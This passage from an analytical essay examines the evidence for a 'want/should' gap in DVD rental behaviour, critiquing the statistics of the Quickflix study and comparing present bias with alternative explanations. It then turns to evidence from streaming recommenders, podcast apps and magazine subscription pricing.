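Putting the should film first goes with a rise in the reversal rate from roughly 12% to 13.3%, or about one additional reversal in every 77 pairs. The body of the article explains that this is an increase of 1.3 percentage points, or about 11% in relative terms. The abstract gives this as "a 1.3% increase" from a baseline rate of 12%, which is easy to misread as a rise to about 12.2%. INFORMS, the publisher, repeats the ambiguous wording without the explanation in its press release, *DVD Rental Companies Forecast How Long Customers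 Will Retain Movies* (2009).

In an earlier version of the paper, a working paper revised in April 2008, Milkman and colleagues put the increase at 2% and called it "sizeable in magnitude". The published abstract has a figure a third smaller and omits that phrase. The 2% matches the raw difference between 13.3% and 11.3%, but the working paper's abstract doesn't include the calculation.

Press accounts made the effect sound much larger. Martin wrote that the films people order first are "highly likely" to be the ones they least want to watch first, though about 88% of the pairs showed no reversal. TechRadar's *DVD renters choose high brow but watch low brow* reported that most users placed highbrow films towards the top of their lists, but customers ranked the more should-like film first in 50.3% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

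By these counts, the more should-like film was ahead in 50.3% of the advance rankings. If every pair without a reversal came back in the order sent, that film was returned first in about 49.2% of pairs, which makes the want/should gap about one percentage point. The gap is smaller than the 2-point difference in reversal rates because reversals in one direction partly cancel reversals in the other.

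### Pairs with no chance of a reversal

In many of the 11,964 pairs, the customer probably had no choice about which film to watch first. Suppose Quickflix ships a customer a documentary on Monday. She watches it on Wednesday and posts it back on Thursday, just before an action film arrives. Quickflix receives the documentary on Saturday. The researchers' rules count this as a valid pair because the action film arrived before Quickflix received the documentary. But the customer never had both discs at home unwatched, so she could not have changed her mind about the order.

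Such pairs can't produce a reversal, so they lower both rates. If half of all pairs were like this, the reversal rate among the rest would be about 24% instead of 12%, and the effect would be 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.3. The researchers rightly call their estimate conservative for this reason. But the relative increase would still be 11% if such pairs were equally common in both groups, because they would shrink the baseline and the effect by the same proportion.

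The researchers didn't know how long each disc spent in the post, so they could not subtract the exact time. They assumed one day for every shipment, which they say is almost certainly too short. When they assumed longer postal times, the estimated effect grew. They kept the one-day assumption because too long an estimate might have skewed the sample toward films that customers tend to keep longer, which would have exaggerated the effect.

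### Whether the queue order was a real choice

The test also assumes that a customer's ranking reflects what she wanted at the time. Some people may add titles as they hear about them and never rearrange the list. Suppose such a customer slightly prefers want films, both in advance and on the night. If a documentary is ahead of an action film on her list, she is likely to watch the action film first, but if the action film is already ahead, she has no reason to change the order. Her records will show more reversals in pairs where the should film came first, as present bias predicts, even though her preferences never changed.

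The almost even split between the two kinds of pair is consistent with this explanation, since a list in arbitrary order would put the should film first about half the time. It is also consistent with customers ranking their films carefully and liking both kinds about equally in advance. The article doesn't report whether the effect is stronger among customers who had moved titles up and down their queues. That comparison could help distinguish the two explanations, because those customers' order is more likely to be deliberate.

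### One customer at a time

An average effect of 2% could come from a slight tendency in almost everyone or a strong tendency in a few people. To find out which, Milkman and colleagues ran a separate holding-time regression for each of the 3,915 customers with enough rentals. The relationship between score and holding time was positive for 55% of them. They ran the same analysis on order reversals for the 818 customers who had enough of them, and the relationship was again positive for 55%. If the score were unrelated to behaviour, both figures should be close to 50%, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference in samples this large.

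An individual customer had only about 26 rentals, so the estimate for each customer is mostly noise. The standard error, the usual measure of that noise, is 0.18 percentage points for the whole sample of 101,545 rentals. It grows with the square root of the reduction in sample size, so it is about 11 points for a single customer. The results therefore don't establish that 55% of customers are present-biased, although the researchers suggest that they give a sense of that percentage.

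If every customer had the same true effect of 2%, then with an error that large, only about 57% would show a positive relationship and 43% would show a negative one by chance. The observed 55% is therefore roughly what would appear if everyone had the same slight tendency, but it would also appear if a minority had a strong tendency and the others had none. For this reason, the figure can't be used to work out how many people put off should films.

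The individual regressions also gave larger average effects than the main analysis, about 5% per standard deviation for holding time and nearly 6 percentage points for reversals. The researchers note that the 818 customers in these regressions rented more often than the rest, which may bias the numbers. The reversal figure has a further problem, because customers who never reversed a pair could not be included. The 818 supplied about 5,200 pairs, so their reversal rate could have been as high as 28%, compared with 12% for the full sample. A group that reverses more often would be expected to show a larger effect in percentage points.

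### Return dates and viewing dates

Return dates are only a rough guide to what customers watched first. A customer may list a documentary ahead of an action film but watch the action film first. If she returns both on the same day, the records don't show that she changed the order. Another customer may watch the documentary first but lend it to her sister for a week and return it after the action film, so she appears to have changed the order when she didn't. These errors probably obscure real patterns more than they create false ones, unless people are especially likely to lend out or rewatch one kind of film.

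Some discs also went back unwatched. Martin quotes the economist Zubin Jelveh on renters who leave the serious film in its envelope until they realise they will never watch it, and then post it back. A film returned this way after several weeks has a long holding time and correctly counts as one the customer put off. But if the customer gives up after three days, the short holding time counts as evidence against the gap, even though she never watched the should film.

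A Quickflix customer is an account, which a whole household may share. One partner might manage the queue and put the documentary first, while the other gets home earlier and puts on the thriller. The records would then seem to show one person changing her mind, when two people with stable tastes had each made one choice. The researchers compare each customer with herself, but that doesn't solve the problem if a couple shares the account.

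### How precise the estimates are

The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published estimates and their standard errors.

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Holding time, per standard deviation of the score | +2.1% | 1.7% to 2.4% |
| Chance of a reversal, per standard deviation of difference between the films | +0.8 points | 0.2 to 1.4 points |
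| Chance of a reversal, should film first compared with want film first | +1.3 points | −0.1 to 2.7 points |

The best-known estimate, 1.3 points, is the least certain. The article reports it as significant at the 5% level, but with the printed standard error of 0.7 points, the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Both numbers are rounded, so the unrounded interval may exclude zero. The statistical evidence is somewhat stronger for the version that uses the size of the score difference, and much stronger for the holding-time result than for either.

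All three intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers clustered their standard errors by customer, which accounts for similarities among one person's rentals. But each film has one should-minus-want score, and many customers rented the same films. The 101,545 rentals came from at most 17,258 titles, an average of about six rentals each, and the popular titles must have had far more. If a popular drama is so gloomy that everyone who rents it puts off watching it, its 200 rentals count as 200 pieces of evidence about should films, even though they are closer to one piece of evidence about that drama.

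A common approximation says that the standard error should grow by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of rentals per film and ρ (rho) is the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that rentals of the same film have in common. With 200 rentals per film and a ρ of just 0.01, the factor is about 1.7. The holding-time estimate is more than 11 times its standard error, so it would easily survive an adjustment of that size. The stronger of the two reversal estimates is only about 2.7 times its standard error, and a factor of 1.4 would be enough to make it insignificant at the 5% level. The adjustment for reversals might well be smaller than that, since each film appears in fewer pairs than rentals. Clustering by film as well as by customer would settle the question.

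The standard errors also include no reported adjustment for uncertainty in the scores, which come from a formula fitted to 500 films. For example, the formula adds 1.15 points for an Australian film, although that estimate is not significantly different from zero. *Kokoda Frontline* may top the list partly because of this uncertain bonus. The five research assistants' ratings offer some reassurance, because they produced a new formula that barely changed the main estimates, but the assistants rated the same 500 films.

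## Possible causes of the gap

Milkman and colleagues consider present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate payoffs, the most compelling explanation for the Quickflix results. But a customer may also leave a documentary unwatched because she is waiting for a quiet afternoon, because her boyfriend hates documentaries, or because she never seriously meant to watch it.

A cause can explain a change of order only if it makes the documentary look better when she ranks the films than when she chooses what to watch. A constant fact she already knows about usually can't do this. If she is tired every Saturday and knows it, she can allow for that on Monday and rank the action film first. So unless she is present-biased, tiredness, company and mood produce a gap only when they vary unpredictably or she misjudges them.

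### Saving a film for the right mood

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. A customer may rarely want to watch a serious film but be very glad to have one at home when she does. If so, keeping a documentary for weeks is not procrastination.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, use an example about snacks to show that rare, strong moods can make people without present bias change their minds in one direction. The same numbers work for films. Suppose that on four evenings out of five a viewer prefers the action film by 1 point of utility, and on the fifth she prefers the documentary by 5 points. If she has to pick one film before she knows her mood, the documentary is better on average:

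0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

A viewer picks the documentary in advance, but if someone offers her a swap on the night, she takes the action film four times out of five. In the original snack example, 38% of people don't know their mood in advance. About half of everyone then chooses the healthy snack in advance, only 20% choose it on the day, and nobody switches from the unhealthy snack to the healthy one.

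Quickflix customers had an easier choice because they could keep both films at home and wait, though the unwatched film took up one of their three slots. A commenter on Farrell's 2004 post about Netflix argued that a subscriber who leaves a "virtue" film in one slot still gets a good deal if she keeps watching other films.

If the gap comes from option value, the customer is saving the documentary for a certain mood and will watch it when she is in that mood. If it comes from present bias, she may put it off even then, because the action film is still more fun at that moment.

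### Misjudging a future mood

*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* defines projection bias as the tendency to overestimate how similar one's future tastes will be to one's current tastes. A customer who adds a documentary to her queue while she is rested and curious may expect to feel the same way on Saturday night.

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) found this kind of error with snacks. Participants chose between fruit and junk food a week ahead, then got an unexpected chance to switch when the snack arrived. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) gives the percentages. Of the people hungry on both occasions, 78% chose junk food in advance, compared with 26% of those hungry on neither. The two groups hungry on only one occasion were at 44% and 54%. These figures imply that being hungry while choosing raised the share picking junk food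 by at least 18 percentage points, even though nobody would eat the snack for a week.

Cinema ticket sales provide similar evidence. Buchheim and Kolaska (2016), in *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor-Movie Tickets*, studied online orders at an open-air cinema in Munich that shows its films in any weather and gives no refunds. Advance orders, including those placed weeks ahead, were 40 to 50% higher on completely clear days than on completely cloudy ones, although the weather on the day of purchase barely predicted the weather on the night of the screening. People who bought in beautiful weather were also more likely to leave their tickets unused. Projection bias would explain this, but sunshine may also remind people of the cinema.

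Projection bias produces a want/should gap only if people tend to fill their queues in a more serious mood than the one in which they watch. That seems plausible for someone who adds films after reading reviews at lunchtime and watches them at ten at night. Someone who edits her queue when she is exhausted would make the opposite mistake and order too many comedies.

Projection bias also does not easily explain the 1999 film experiment. People who chose three films at one sitting were in roughly the same mood for all three choices. If they had only projected that mood onto the following days, they would have had no reason to pick more highbrow films for later.

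### Greater liking, length and tiredness

Customers might keep should films longer because they like them more and want to watch them again or lend them to friends. Milkman and colleagues tested this using each film's popularity, measured as the number of rentals divided by the number of days it was available. Should films were slightly less popular than want films (the correlation between popularity and the should-minus-want score was −0.11), and customers returned popular films sooner. Adjusting for popularity hardly changed the main estimates. The effect on holding time grew by more than 30% when the researchers looked only at the 200 most popular films, and the effect on order reversals grew by nearly 80% when they looked only at the 1,500 most popular.

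Popularity is an imperfect measure of liking, because a niche documentary may have few renters who all love it. Quickflix's user ratings are a better one. In the regression that used each film's separate attributes, the average user rating had no significant relationship with holding time. Together these checks make it unlikely that greater liking explains most of the effect.

Running time is also an unlikely explanation because, like holding time, it made little difference to order reversals. The researchers estimated that making the first film in a pair 90 minutes longer than the second would raise the chance of a reversal by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

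A short film can still take effort to watch. Another commenter on Farrell's post said that at the end of a long day he had often rejected subtitled black-and-white classics for "bloody shlock". The Quickflix regressions include the weekday each disc was shipped, but no information about the evening the customer watched it or how tired she was. If tiredness is the cause, customers should also put off want films that require concentration, such as complicated thrillers, and the gap should shrink on evenings when they are rested.

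Tiredness and present bias can also work together. The effort of reading subtitles is immediate, so a present-biased viewer gives it extra weight on the night. Evidence that tired people avoid documentaries would therefore not rule out present bias.

### Company and self-image

People often build a queue alone and watch with someone else. A woman may rank a documentary first on Monday and then agree to a comedy with her boyfriend on Saturday, though her own preferences haven't changed. If this is common, the gap should be larger in shared households and mostly disappear when the same person chooses and watches alone. Company could also narrow the gap, since a friend who loves foreign films might get her to watch one she would otherwise have left unwatched.

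She may have added the documentary to her queue because doing so takes little effort and lets her think of herself as someone who watches documentaries, even if she doubts that she will play it. Read and colleagues raise a related concern about an earlier experiment with money, in which participants could later reverse their first choices. People who know that a choice isn't binding may think less about it or give the answer that looks better. A queue has the same weakness, because ranking a film first doesn't oblige anyone to watch it first.

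If self-image is the cause, customers will return many should films unplayed or delete them before Quickflix ships them. They would also order fewer should films if they had to watch whatever they ordered. Present bias wouldn't cause that drop, because a present-biased customer does want to watch a should film when she ranks it. The Quickflix study didn't test company or self-image as a cause.

### What renters said about themselves

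Milkman and colleagues also surveyed people with experience of renting DVDs, whom they recruited through a market research firm. They asked those who had ever rented a should film before a want film, but returned the two out of order, why they thought they had done so. The 121 people who answered had three explanations to choose from:

| Explanation | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| The want film was more appealing when the moment to choose came | 64.5% | 78 |
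| They were keeping the should film for when they were in the mood | 31.4% | 38 |
| They liked the should film so much more that they kept it longer | 4.1% | 5 |

The researchers interpret the most common answer as procrastination and therefore as support for present bias. But a viewer who was tired, or who had misjudged her mood, could truthfully give the same answer. The survey didn't offer tiredness or a partner's wishes as options, and few people would admit that they ordered a film to feel cultured.

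The second answer is also ambiguous. The researchers point out that it is consistent with option value, but also with present bias, if renters wrongly expect to be in the mood later. The survey is most useful as further evidence against greater liking as an explanation, which only five people chose.

### Whether customers learn

The researchers' main argument against option value rests on whether customers' behavior changes with experience. If it makes sense to save documentaries for the right mood, customers should keep doing it however many discs they rent, but if they are procrastinating, they may notice and find ways to stop.

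To test this, the researchers counted how many discs each customer had rented since 1 January 2006 and let the effect of the should-minus-want score vary with that count. The result was

effect of the score = 0.0208 − 0.0079 × z

where z is the customer's experience in standard deviations above the average. At average experience, the effect is the same as the main estimate, about 2.1%. One standard deviation above average, it is 0.0129, or about 1.3%. The researchers conclude that customers learn about their present bias and take successful steps to curb it.

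Several other findings fit this conclusion. The effect fell faster with experience among the newest customers, who presumably had the most to learn. Experienced customers didn't avoid the problem by ordering fewer should films. A similar analysis of order reversals found a result in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

However, in the same regression, customers kept all films about 3% longer for each additional standard deviation of experience, so faster returns of should films don't explain why the gap in holding times narrowed. The next table combines the two effects for a want film one standard deviation below the average score and a should film one standard deviation above it. Each figure is relative to an average film at average experience.

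| Customer's experience | Want film | Should film |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −2.1% | +2.1% |
| One standard deviation above average | +1.7% | +4.3% |

With more experience, customers kept both films longer, but the increase was larger for the want film. This is odd if they had learned to stop putting off documentaries. They may still have learned this but become slower with every disc for another reason, such as the novelty of the service wearing off.

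Experienced customers may also differ from inexperienced ones in ways that experience didn't cause. A customer with a high rental count since January is usually a heavy renter. The regression allows each customer to have her own average holding time, but not her own want/should gap. If heavy renters had a smaller gap from the start, the regression could show a decline even if nobody learned anything.

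The researchers partly addressed this by running a separate regression for each of 1,900 customers who had rented more than 20 discs. The effect of the score fell with experience for 51.4% of them. The article reports this as significant at the 5% level, but it compares 51.4% with 48.6%, the share for whom the effect didn't fall. The right comparison is with 50%, the share expected by chance, which gives a p-value of about 0.22. Customers may still have learned, because each customer's estimate is so noisy that even if all of them had learned at the estimated rate, the share would probably have been no higher than about 54%.

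If customers did learn, they may have learned to predict what they would feel like watching rather than to control themselves. A new subscriber may not know how rarely she feels like watching a documentary. After a few months she can predict this better and order documentaries only when she has a free weekend ahead. Her holding times for should films would then fall relative to those for other films, even if she had never been present-biased. Read and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 1984 study of women who had decided against anaesthesia during childbirth. Many changed their minds when labour became painful, but nearly all of these were first-time mothers, who might well have underestimated the pain.

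Experience doesn't always improve predictions. Buchheim and Kolaska found that repeat customers at the Munich cinema, even those who had already sat through a rainy film night, responded to the weather on the day of purchase at least as strongly as the average customer did. DVD renters may learn faster, since they see the unwatched disc at home every evening and are reminded of their mistake.

Better queue management would also narrow the gap. One subscriber who commented on Farrell's post kept no more than one "virtue" film at home at a time. A customer might adopt this rule because she knows she is present-biased, which would support the researchers' interpretation, but a customer without present bias might also adopt it because one documentary is enough for the few evenings when she wants one. The experience result is therefore weak evidence against option value, because customers who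 save films for the right mood can also get better at doing so.

### What tests with money found

Milkman and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible but favour present bias, partly because much earlier research supports it. Much of that research, however, is cross-sectional, meaning people answer questions at a single time about rewards at different delays. A typical participant chooses between $100 now and $110 in four weeks, and also between $100 in 26 weeks and $110 in 30 weeks. Many people take the smaller sum in the first choice and the larger sum in the second.

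Read and colleagues argue that this pattern doesn't show that anyone would change their mind as time passed. A boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks has good reason to want $100 now, and he can still stick to a plan to wait for $110 later in the year. A longitudinal test avoids this problem because it follows the same person's choice between the same rewards over time.

In their first experiment, 128 people chose by email on four consecutive Tuesdays between pairs of payments, such as £20 within a day or £21 in a week. Each week they chose again between the payments still to come, and one participant in fifteen received the money for one of their choices. In the first week, 47% chose the smaller payment when it was immediate and 38% or 39% when it was further off, which is the usual cross-sectional pattern. But the same people didn't become more likely to take the smaller payment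 as it came closer.

In the second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 Amazon gift certificate and a $21 certificate two weeks later. They first chose three weeks ahead, then unexpectedly got to choose again when the $20 certificate could reach them within an hour.

This table compares the changes of mind in these experiments with those in three earlier longitudinal studies. Ainslie and Haendel offered money to patients in a substance abuse programme, and Sayman and Onculer offered it to MBA students. In Read and van Leeuwen's study of snacks, junk food counts as the more immediately rewarding option.

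| Study | Switched to the more immediate reward | Switched away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel (1983) | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Onculer (2009) | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | 19 | 20 |
| Read and van Leeuwen, snacks | 70 | 5 |

If present bias affected every kind of reward in the same way, most changes of mind about money would have been towards the earlier payment. In the two 2012 experiments, the changes were split almost evenly between the earlier and later payments. Read and colleagues suspect that the two earlier money studies had opposite results because of social pressure, since their participants saw each other every day and could discuss their choices. The patients may have encouraged each other to have cash for the weekend, while the MBA students may have encouraged each other to take the better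 return.

These results don't rule out present bias in film choice. A gift certificate gives little pleasure when it arrives in an inbox, but a film starts to entertain within minutes, so films may be more like snacks than money. Still, the results make it harder to treat present bias as the default explanation for a reversal. Read and colleagues say that a reversal is evidence of present bias only if it is clear which option has the earlier benefits and the person learns nothing new about the options after the first choice. The Quickflix records don't clearly meet either condition. The film scores come from strangers, and by Saturday a customer may have read a bad review or had an exhausting week.

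How people think about distant and near events may also contribute to the gap. Read and colleagues describe an experiment by Trope and Liberman (2000) in which people chose between a dry, informative film and a funny, uninformative one. When prompted with the goal of learning about a topic, they chose the informative film for the distant future and the funny one for immediate viewing. When prompted with the goal of getting into a good mood, they were more likely to choose the funny film for the future than for the present. Present bias can't explain this second result, but Trope and Liberman's theory can, because it holds that people judge distant events mainly by their most important goal and near events by their details.

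### How to tell the causes apart

Strack and Taubinsky list the Quickflix study among those whose designs can't by themselves establish inconsistent preferences. For a choice between two options, they prove that changes of mind rule out consistent preferences only if the person always reverses the earlier choice. If the person reverses it only some of the time, moods or information that arrive between the two choices could be the reason. They still think it unlikely to be a coincidence that people in most studies tend to switch towards the more immediately gratifying option.

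Their solution is to measure how strongly people prefer one option, as well as which one they choose. The published version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026), calls this "pricing out" the alternatives. For example, a viewer could say on Monday how much of a payment due next month she would give up to watch the documentary on Saturday instead of the action film, then answer the same question on the night. Suppose her Monday answer is $1, but on the night she values the action film $1 more on 80% of Saturdays and the documentary $5 more on the other 20%. On average, the documentary is then worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to her on the night. Changing moods alone can't explain the fall from $1 to $0.20 if she predicts them correctly on average and if next month's money is worth the same to her in every mood.

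The fall could still come from present bias or from wrong predictions, so researchers would also need to ask people to predict their moods. The table shows which observations would distinguish between the causes in each main pair.

| Causes | Observation | What each cause predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias or option value | Price the two films in advance and on many nights | Under present bias, the should film loses value on average. Under option value, its average value stays the same. |
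| Present bias or projection bias | Randomly assign people in the same mood to choose for tonight or for next week | Present bias produces a gap. Projection bias alone produces little or none. |
| Option value or projection bias | Ask for mood forecasts and compare them with later moods | Under option value, forecasts are right on average. Under projection bias, they lean towards the mood at the time of asking. |
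| Present bias or greater liking | Record when people play each film, as well as when they return it | Under present bias, people play the should film late. Under greater liking, they play it on time and keep it afterwards. |
| Present bias or tiredness | Randomize the time of choice among rested and tired viewers | Present bias produces a gap in both groups. Tiredness produces one mainly among tired viewers. |
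| Present bias or company | Follow people who choose and watch alone | The gap remains under present bias and mostly disappears under company. |
| Present bias or self-image | Make people watch what they choose in advance | Advance choices of should films hold up under present bias and fall under self-image. |
| Option value or self-image | Track should films until people play or discard them | Under option value, people eventually play most of them. Under self-image, they discard many unplayed. |
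| Projection bias or self-image | Pay people for correctly predicting what they will watch | Under projection bias, people still predict the should film. Under self-image, many predict the want film. |
| Tiredness or company | Record sleep and company on each viewing night | Tiredness produces a gap on tired evenings alone. Company produces one on rested evenings with others. |

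## Evidence from streaming and other media records

Milkman and colleagues had to infer from return dates which film a Quickflix customer watched first. A streaming log records the time of every play, so it ought to allow a better test. But with streaming, choosing a film in advance commits the viewer less, and the service has much more influence over what the viewer chooses to watch immediately.

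### From the queue to the watchlist

A streaming subscriber gives up nothing by saving a title, whereas a documentary in a DVD queue would eventually take up one of a DVD subscriber's three slots. The streaming subscriber may save a documentary because she plans to watch it on Sunday, or only because a colleague mentioned it.

A streaming viewer who has saved a documentary also has more alternatives when she sits down to watch. A Quickflix customer chose among the three discs she had at home, while *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) puts Netflix's American catalogue at about 7,000 films and series. The streaming viewer may pass over the documentary for a series she hadn't heard of when she saved it. That isn't a reversal, because she had never ranked the two.

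The service also decides which of those thousands of titles she sees. A disc on top of the television is hard to miss, but she may have to scroll to find a saved documentary, while a thriller fills the top of the homepage.

DVD queues weren't pure records of advance choice either. One commenter on Farrell's 2004 post described subscribers who moved a lowbrow film to the top just before the next disc shipped, while depressing films sank to the bottom and might never ship. A film that never ships has no holding time, so the Quickflix results wouldn't reflect this kind of postponement.

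### What Netflix staff and subscribers have said

Carlos Gomez-Uribe, the Netflix vice president responsible for its personalization algorithms, described something resembling the want/should gap in a *Wired* interview quoted by Gizmodo. He said that many ratings are "aspirational". People rate *Schindler's List* highly but may not want to watch a film like that on a Wednesday night after a long day at work. He also said that many people tell Netflix they often watch foreign films or documentaries, but that in practice this "doesn't happen very much".

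Gomez-Uribe could see what millions of people watched through his job, so his remark deserves more weight than one subscriber's story. But he gave no figures, and he wasn't comparing advance choices with immediate ones. A rating is a judgement of quality, and someone can sincerely give a film five stars without planning to watch anything like it this week. Someone who says "I often watch documentaries" is describing her past behaviour, and she may be wrong because she is flattering herself or remembers documentaries better than sitcoms.

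Subscribers' own accounts are mixed. Some commenters on Farrell's post had cancelled Netflix because serious discs piled up unwatched. Another said that she now watched far more classics and foreign films than before, although she kept them longer than the fun ones. Her experience shows that people can postpone should films and still watch more of them.

The publisher E. Haldeman-Julius sold his Little Blue Books for five cents each with a minimum order of a dollar. One commenter thought this led customers to pad an order of "vice" books with a few "virtue" ones. That's plausible, but the comment cites no sales figures, and people who have to choose 20 books may want variety.

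### How far recommendations change what people watch

Recommendations, which Netflix defines as the titles on a user's personalized homepage, account for about 80% of viewing hours, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a 2026 shareholder letter and *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), so the percentage may be about a decade old. The figure also doesn't mean that recommendations caused 80% of viewing, since many people would have searched for the same titles.

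An experiment gives a better idea of the causal effect. For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix compared two groups drawn from 8,559,252 subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The table shows how the second group differed from the first.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
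| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Plays per visit | +0.47% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

The changes are small because the experiment tested only two months of routine updates to a mature system. The updates also changed which titles people watched. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the titles' squared shares, which is higher when a few titles dominate. The index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays, as both moved away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. The two groups' viewing records differed even though nothing suggests that their tastes did.

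Zielnicki and colleagues estimated the effect of recommendations as a whole. They used 35 days of viewing by about two million American users in early 2025 to fit a model in which

value of a title = match with the user's taste + display bonus + random variation

The display bonus is the extra appeal a title gets from being on the homepage, and it is larger in more prominent positions. The model converts these values into the probability that a user plays each title, or nothing, on a given day. To separate the bonus from taste, the researchers used differences in what similar users saw. Some of these differences exist because Netflix chooses titles to show partly at random to learn how people respond.

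In simulations of other recommenders, random recommendations reduced engagement, the probability of playing anything on a given day, by 16%. Showing everyone the most popular titles reduced it by 12%, and a personalized method from around 2015 reduced it by 4%.

Showing an average user a typical recommended title roughly triples the probability that she plays it. If she had a one in 1,000 chance of playing a documentary on a given day, putting it on her homepage would raise that to about three in 1,000.

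Netflix doesn't show titles to average users, however. It shows them to people it expects to play them, and those people are much more likely to play a recommended title than an average user is to play it without a recommendation. The researchers divided that difference into three parts:

- **Selection (51.3%):** the chosen users were more likely to play the title anyway.
- **Targeting (41.9%):** the chosen users respond more strongly to a recommendation than average users do.
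- **Exposure (6.8%):** a display makes anyone more likely to play the title.

Targeting and exposure both depend on the recommendation, so nearly half of the difference would disappear without it. A play therefore reflects the display as well as the user's preference.

The model behind these figures assumes, for example, that a title's display bonus is the same for every user. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a randomized experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as films or series, and less of the others. The model's predicted shifts in viewing correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts. This supports the model well, although the researchers on both studies had worked for Netflix, as employees or as a paid contractor.

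Neither study sorts titles into want and should films or compares what a user saved with what she later played. Netflix evidently has the data to do so, because Aridor and colleagues could tell whether a session's first play came from a recommendation, a search, a title in progress or a saved list. It is unclear whether anyone has published a study that uses streaming logs to compare the same person's want and should choices.

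The studies do suggest one way a log could exaggerate the gap. Recommenders tend to favor popular titles, because less popular ones generate less data about who likes them. At Quickflix, should films were slightly less popular than want films. If the same is true of streaming, a service may show too few documentaries without anyone intending it, and users will then play fewer of them.

### Following and playing podcasts

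Podcast apps let listeners follow a show now and play its episodes later, much like a film watchlist. Xi et al. (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, treat subscriptions as signals of longer-term intentions than plays. A difference between the shows people follow and the ones they play might therefore look like a want/should gap.

But what a service displays also affects what people follow. *Recommending Podcasts for Cold-Start Users Based on Music Listening and Taste* (2020) describes a Spotify experiment with 800,000 users who had never played a podcast on the service. Half saw ten shows popular in their country and demographic group, and half saw ten chosen partly by their taste in music. Over one week, the second group listened to nearly 50% more minutes of podcasts and followed over 50% more shows.

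A list of followed shows therefore partly reflects what the app displayed. Some listeners may also follow a show only after enjoying an episode, in which case the follow isn't a plan made before an immediate choice.

### What magazine prices suggest

Magazine publishers set separate prices for subscriptions and newsstand copies. A subscriber chooses and pays in advance for issues she will read over the coming year, while a newsstand buyer can start reading at once. Oster and Scott Morton (2005), in *Behavioral Biases Meet the Market*, used this difference to look for present bias in the prices of American magazines.

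The numbers from the earlier film example illustrate the argument, because buying at the newsstand is like choosing a film for tonight and subscribing is like choosing one a week ahead.

| | Value at the newsstand | Value per issue by subscription | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want magazine | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Should magazine | 5.5 | 4 | 0.73 |

The study found that "should" magazines have a higher ratio of subscription price to newsstand price than "want" magazines, as expected if publishers charge what readers will pay.

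Oster and Scott Morton (2004), the working version in *Behavioral decision-making*, gives details for almost 300 magazines. A year's subscription cost 55% of the newsstand price on average, ranging from 16% to 125%. They identified "should" magazines in several ways and adjusted for circulation, advertising rates, the number of issues a year and how easy each magazine was to find.

Magazines that listed their writers' relevant credentials had a ratio about 0.05 higher, or nearly 10% of the average. Compared with other genres, the ratio was 0.14 higher for trade magazines, 0.13 higher for religious ones and 0.07 higher for intellectual ones. Three doctoral students in English rated how much of each magazine's benefit would come in the future. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a ratio about 4% higher.

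Present bias at the newsstand isn't the only possible reason. The working version puts more weight on commitment, meaning that a reader subscribes to make herself read more. She will take the subscription if its price S satisfies

S < (p + c) × n₁ + (n₂ − n₁) × v

Here p is the newsstand price, c is the cost of getting to the newsstand, v is the value of reading an issue, n₁ is the number of issues she would buy singly and n₂ is the number she would read as a subscriber. If p is $5, c is $1, v is $8, n₁ is 4 and n₂ is 9, she would pay up to $64 for a subscription, more than the $60 that all 12 issues cost at the newsstand. A third possible explanation is that readers overestimate how many worthy articles they will read. All three explanations predict the same price pattern.

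The evidence is indirect because publishers set the prices, and the study has no record of what any individual bought or read. Subscribers and newsstand buyers may be different people with different reasons for paying. Oster and Scott Morton tested whether readers' median income explained the pattern for about two-thirds of the magazines and found that it didn't, but they had no data on education. The effect was also weaker for magazines with a larger share of female readers, and they could only speculate about why. Trade magazines showed the largest difference of any genre, perhaps because employers pay for some of those subscriptions. Milkman and colleagues describe market studies of this kind as "one or more levels removed" from people's actual choices.

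### How to analyse a streaming log

A streaming service can follow the same person through many choices, which the magazine study couldn't. For each user, a sound analysis would need:

- the time she saved each title
- every display of that title, with its position and the other titles on the screen
- every play, including how it started and how long it lasted
- the date the title left the catalogue or her watchlist

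Researchers need to know when each title was available, because otherwise a documentary that left the catalogue after three weeks would look like one the user had ignored for a year. Knowing how each play started lets them exclude episodes that began automatically. They should also compare each user's choices only with that same user's other choices, as in the Quickflix study.

Displays can change the conclusion completely, as this invented example shows. It counts displays of each saved title only until the first play.

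| | Saved | Played | Share of saved titles played | Displays | Plays per display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 100 | 20 | 20% | 200 | 10% |
| Comedies | 100 | 45 | 45% | 450 | 10% |

Users played a smaller share of the documentaries they saved than of the comedies. But the service displayed the comedies more than twice as often, and users played each kind 10% of the times it was displayed. The whole difference could therefore come from how often the service displayed each kind, rather than from users avoiding documentaries they had saved.

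Equal rates don't prove that there is no gap, though, because the service doesn't choose displays at random. Suppose it mostly shows documentaries on weekend afternoons, when people are more willing to watch them. The same invented totals could then break down as follows:

| | Weekend afternoons | Weeknights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
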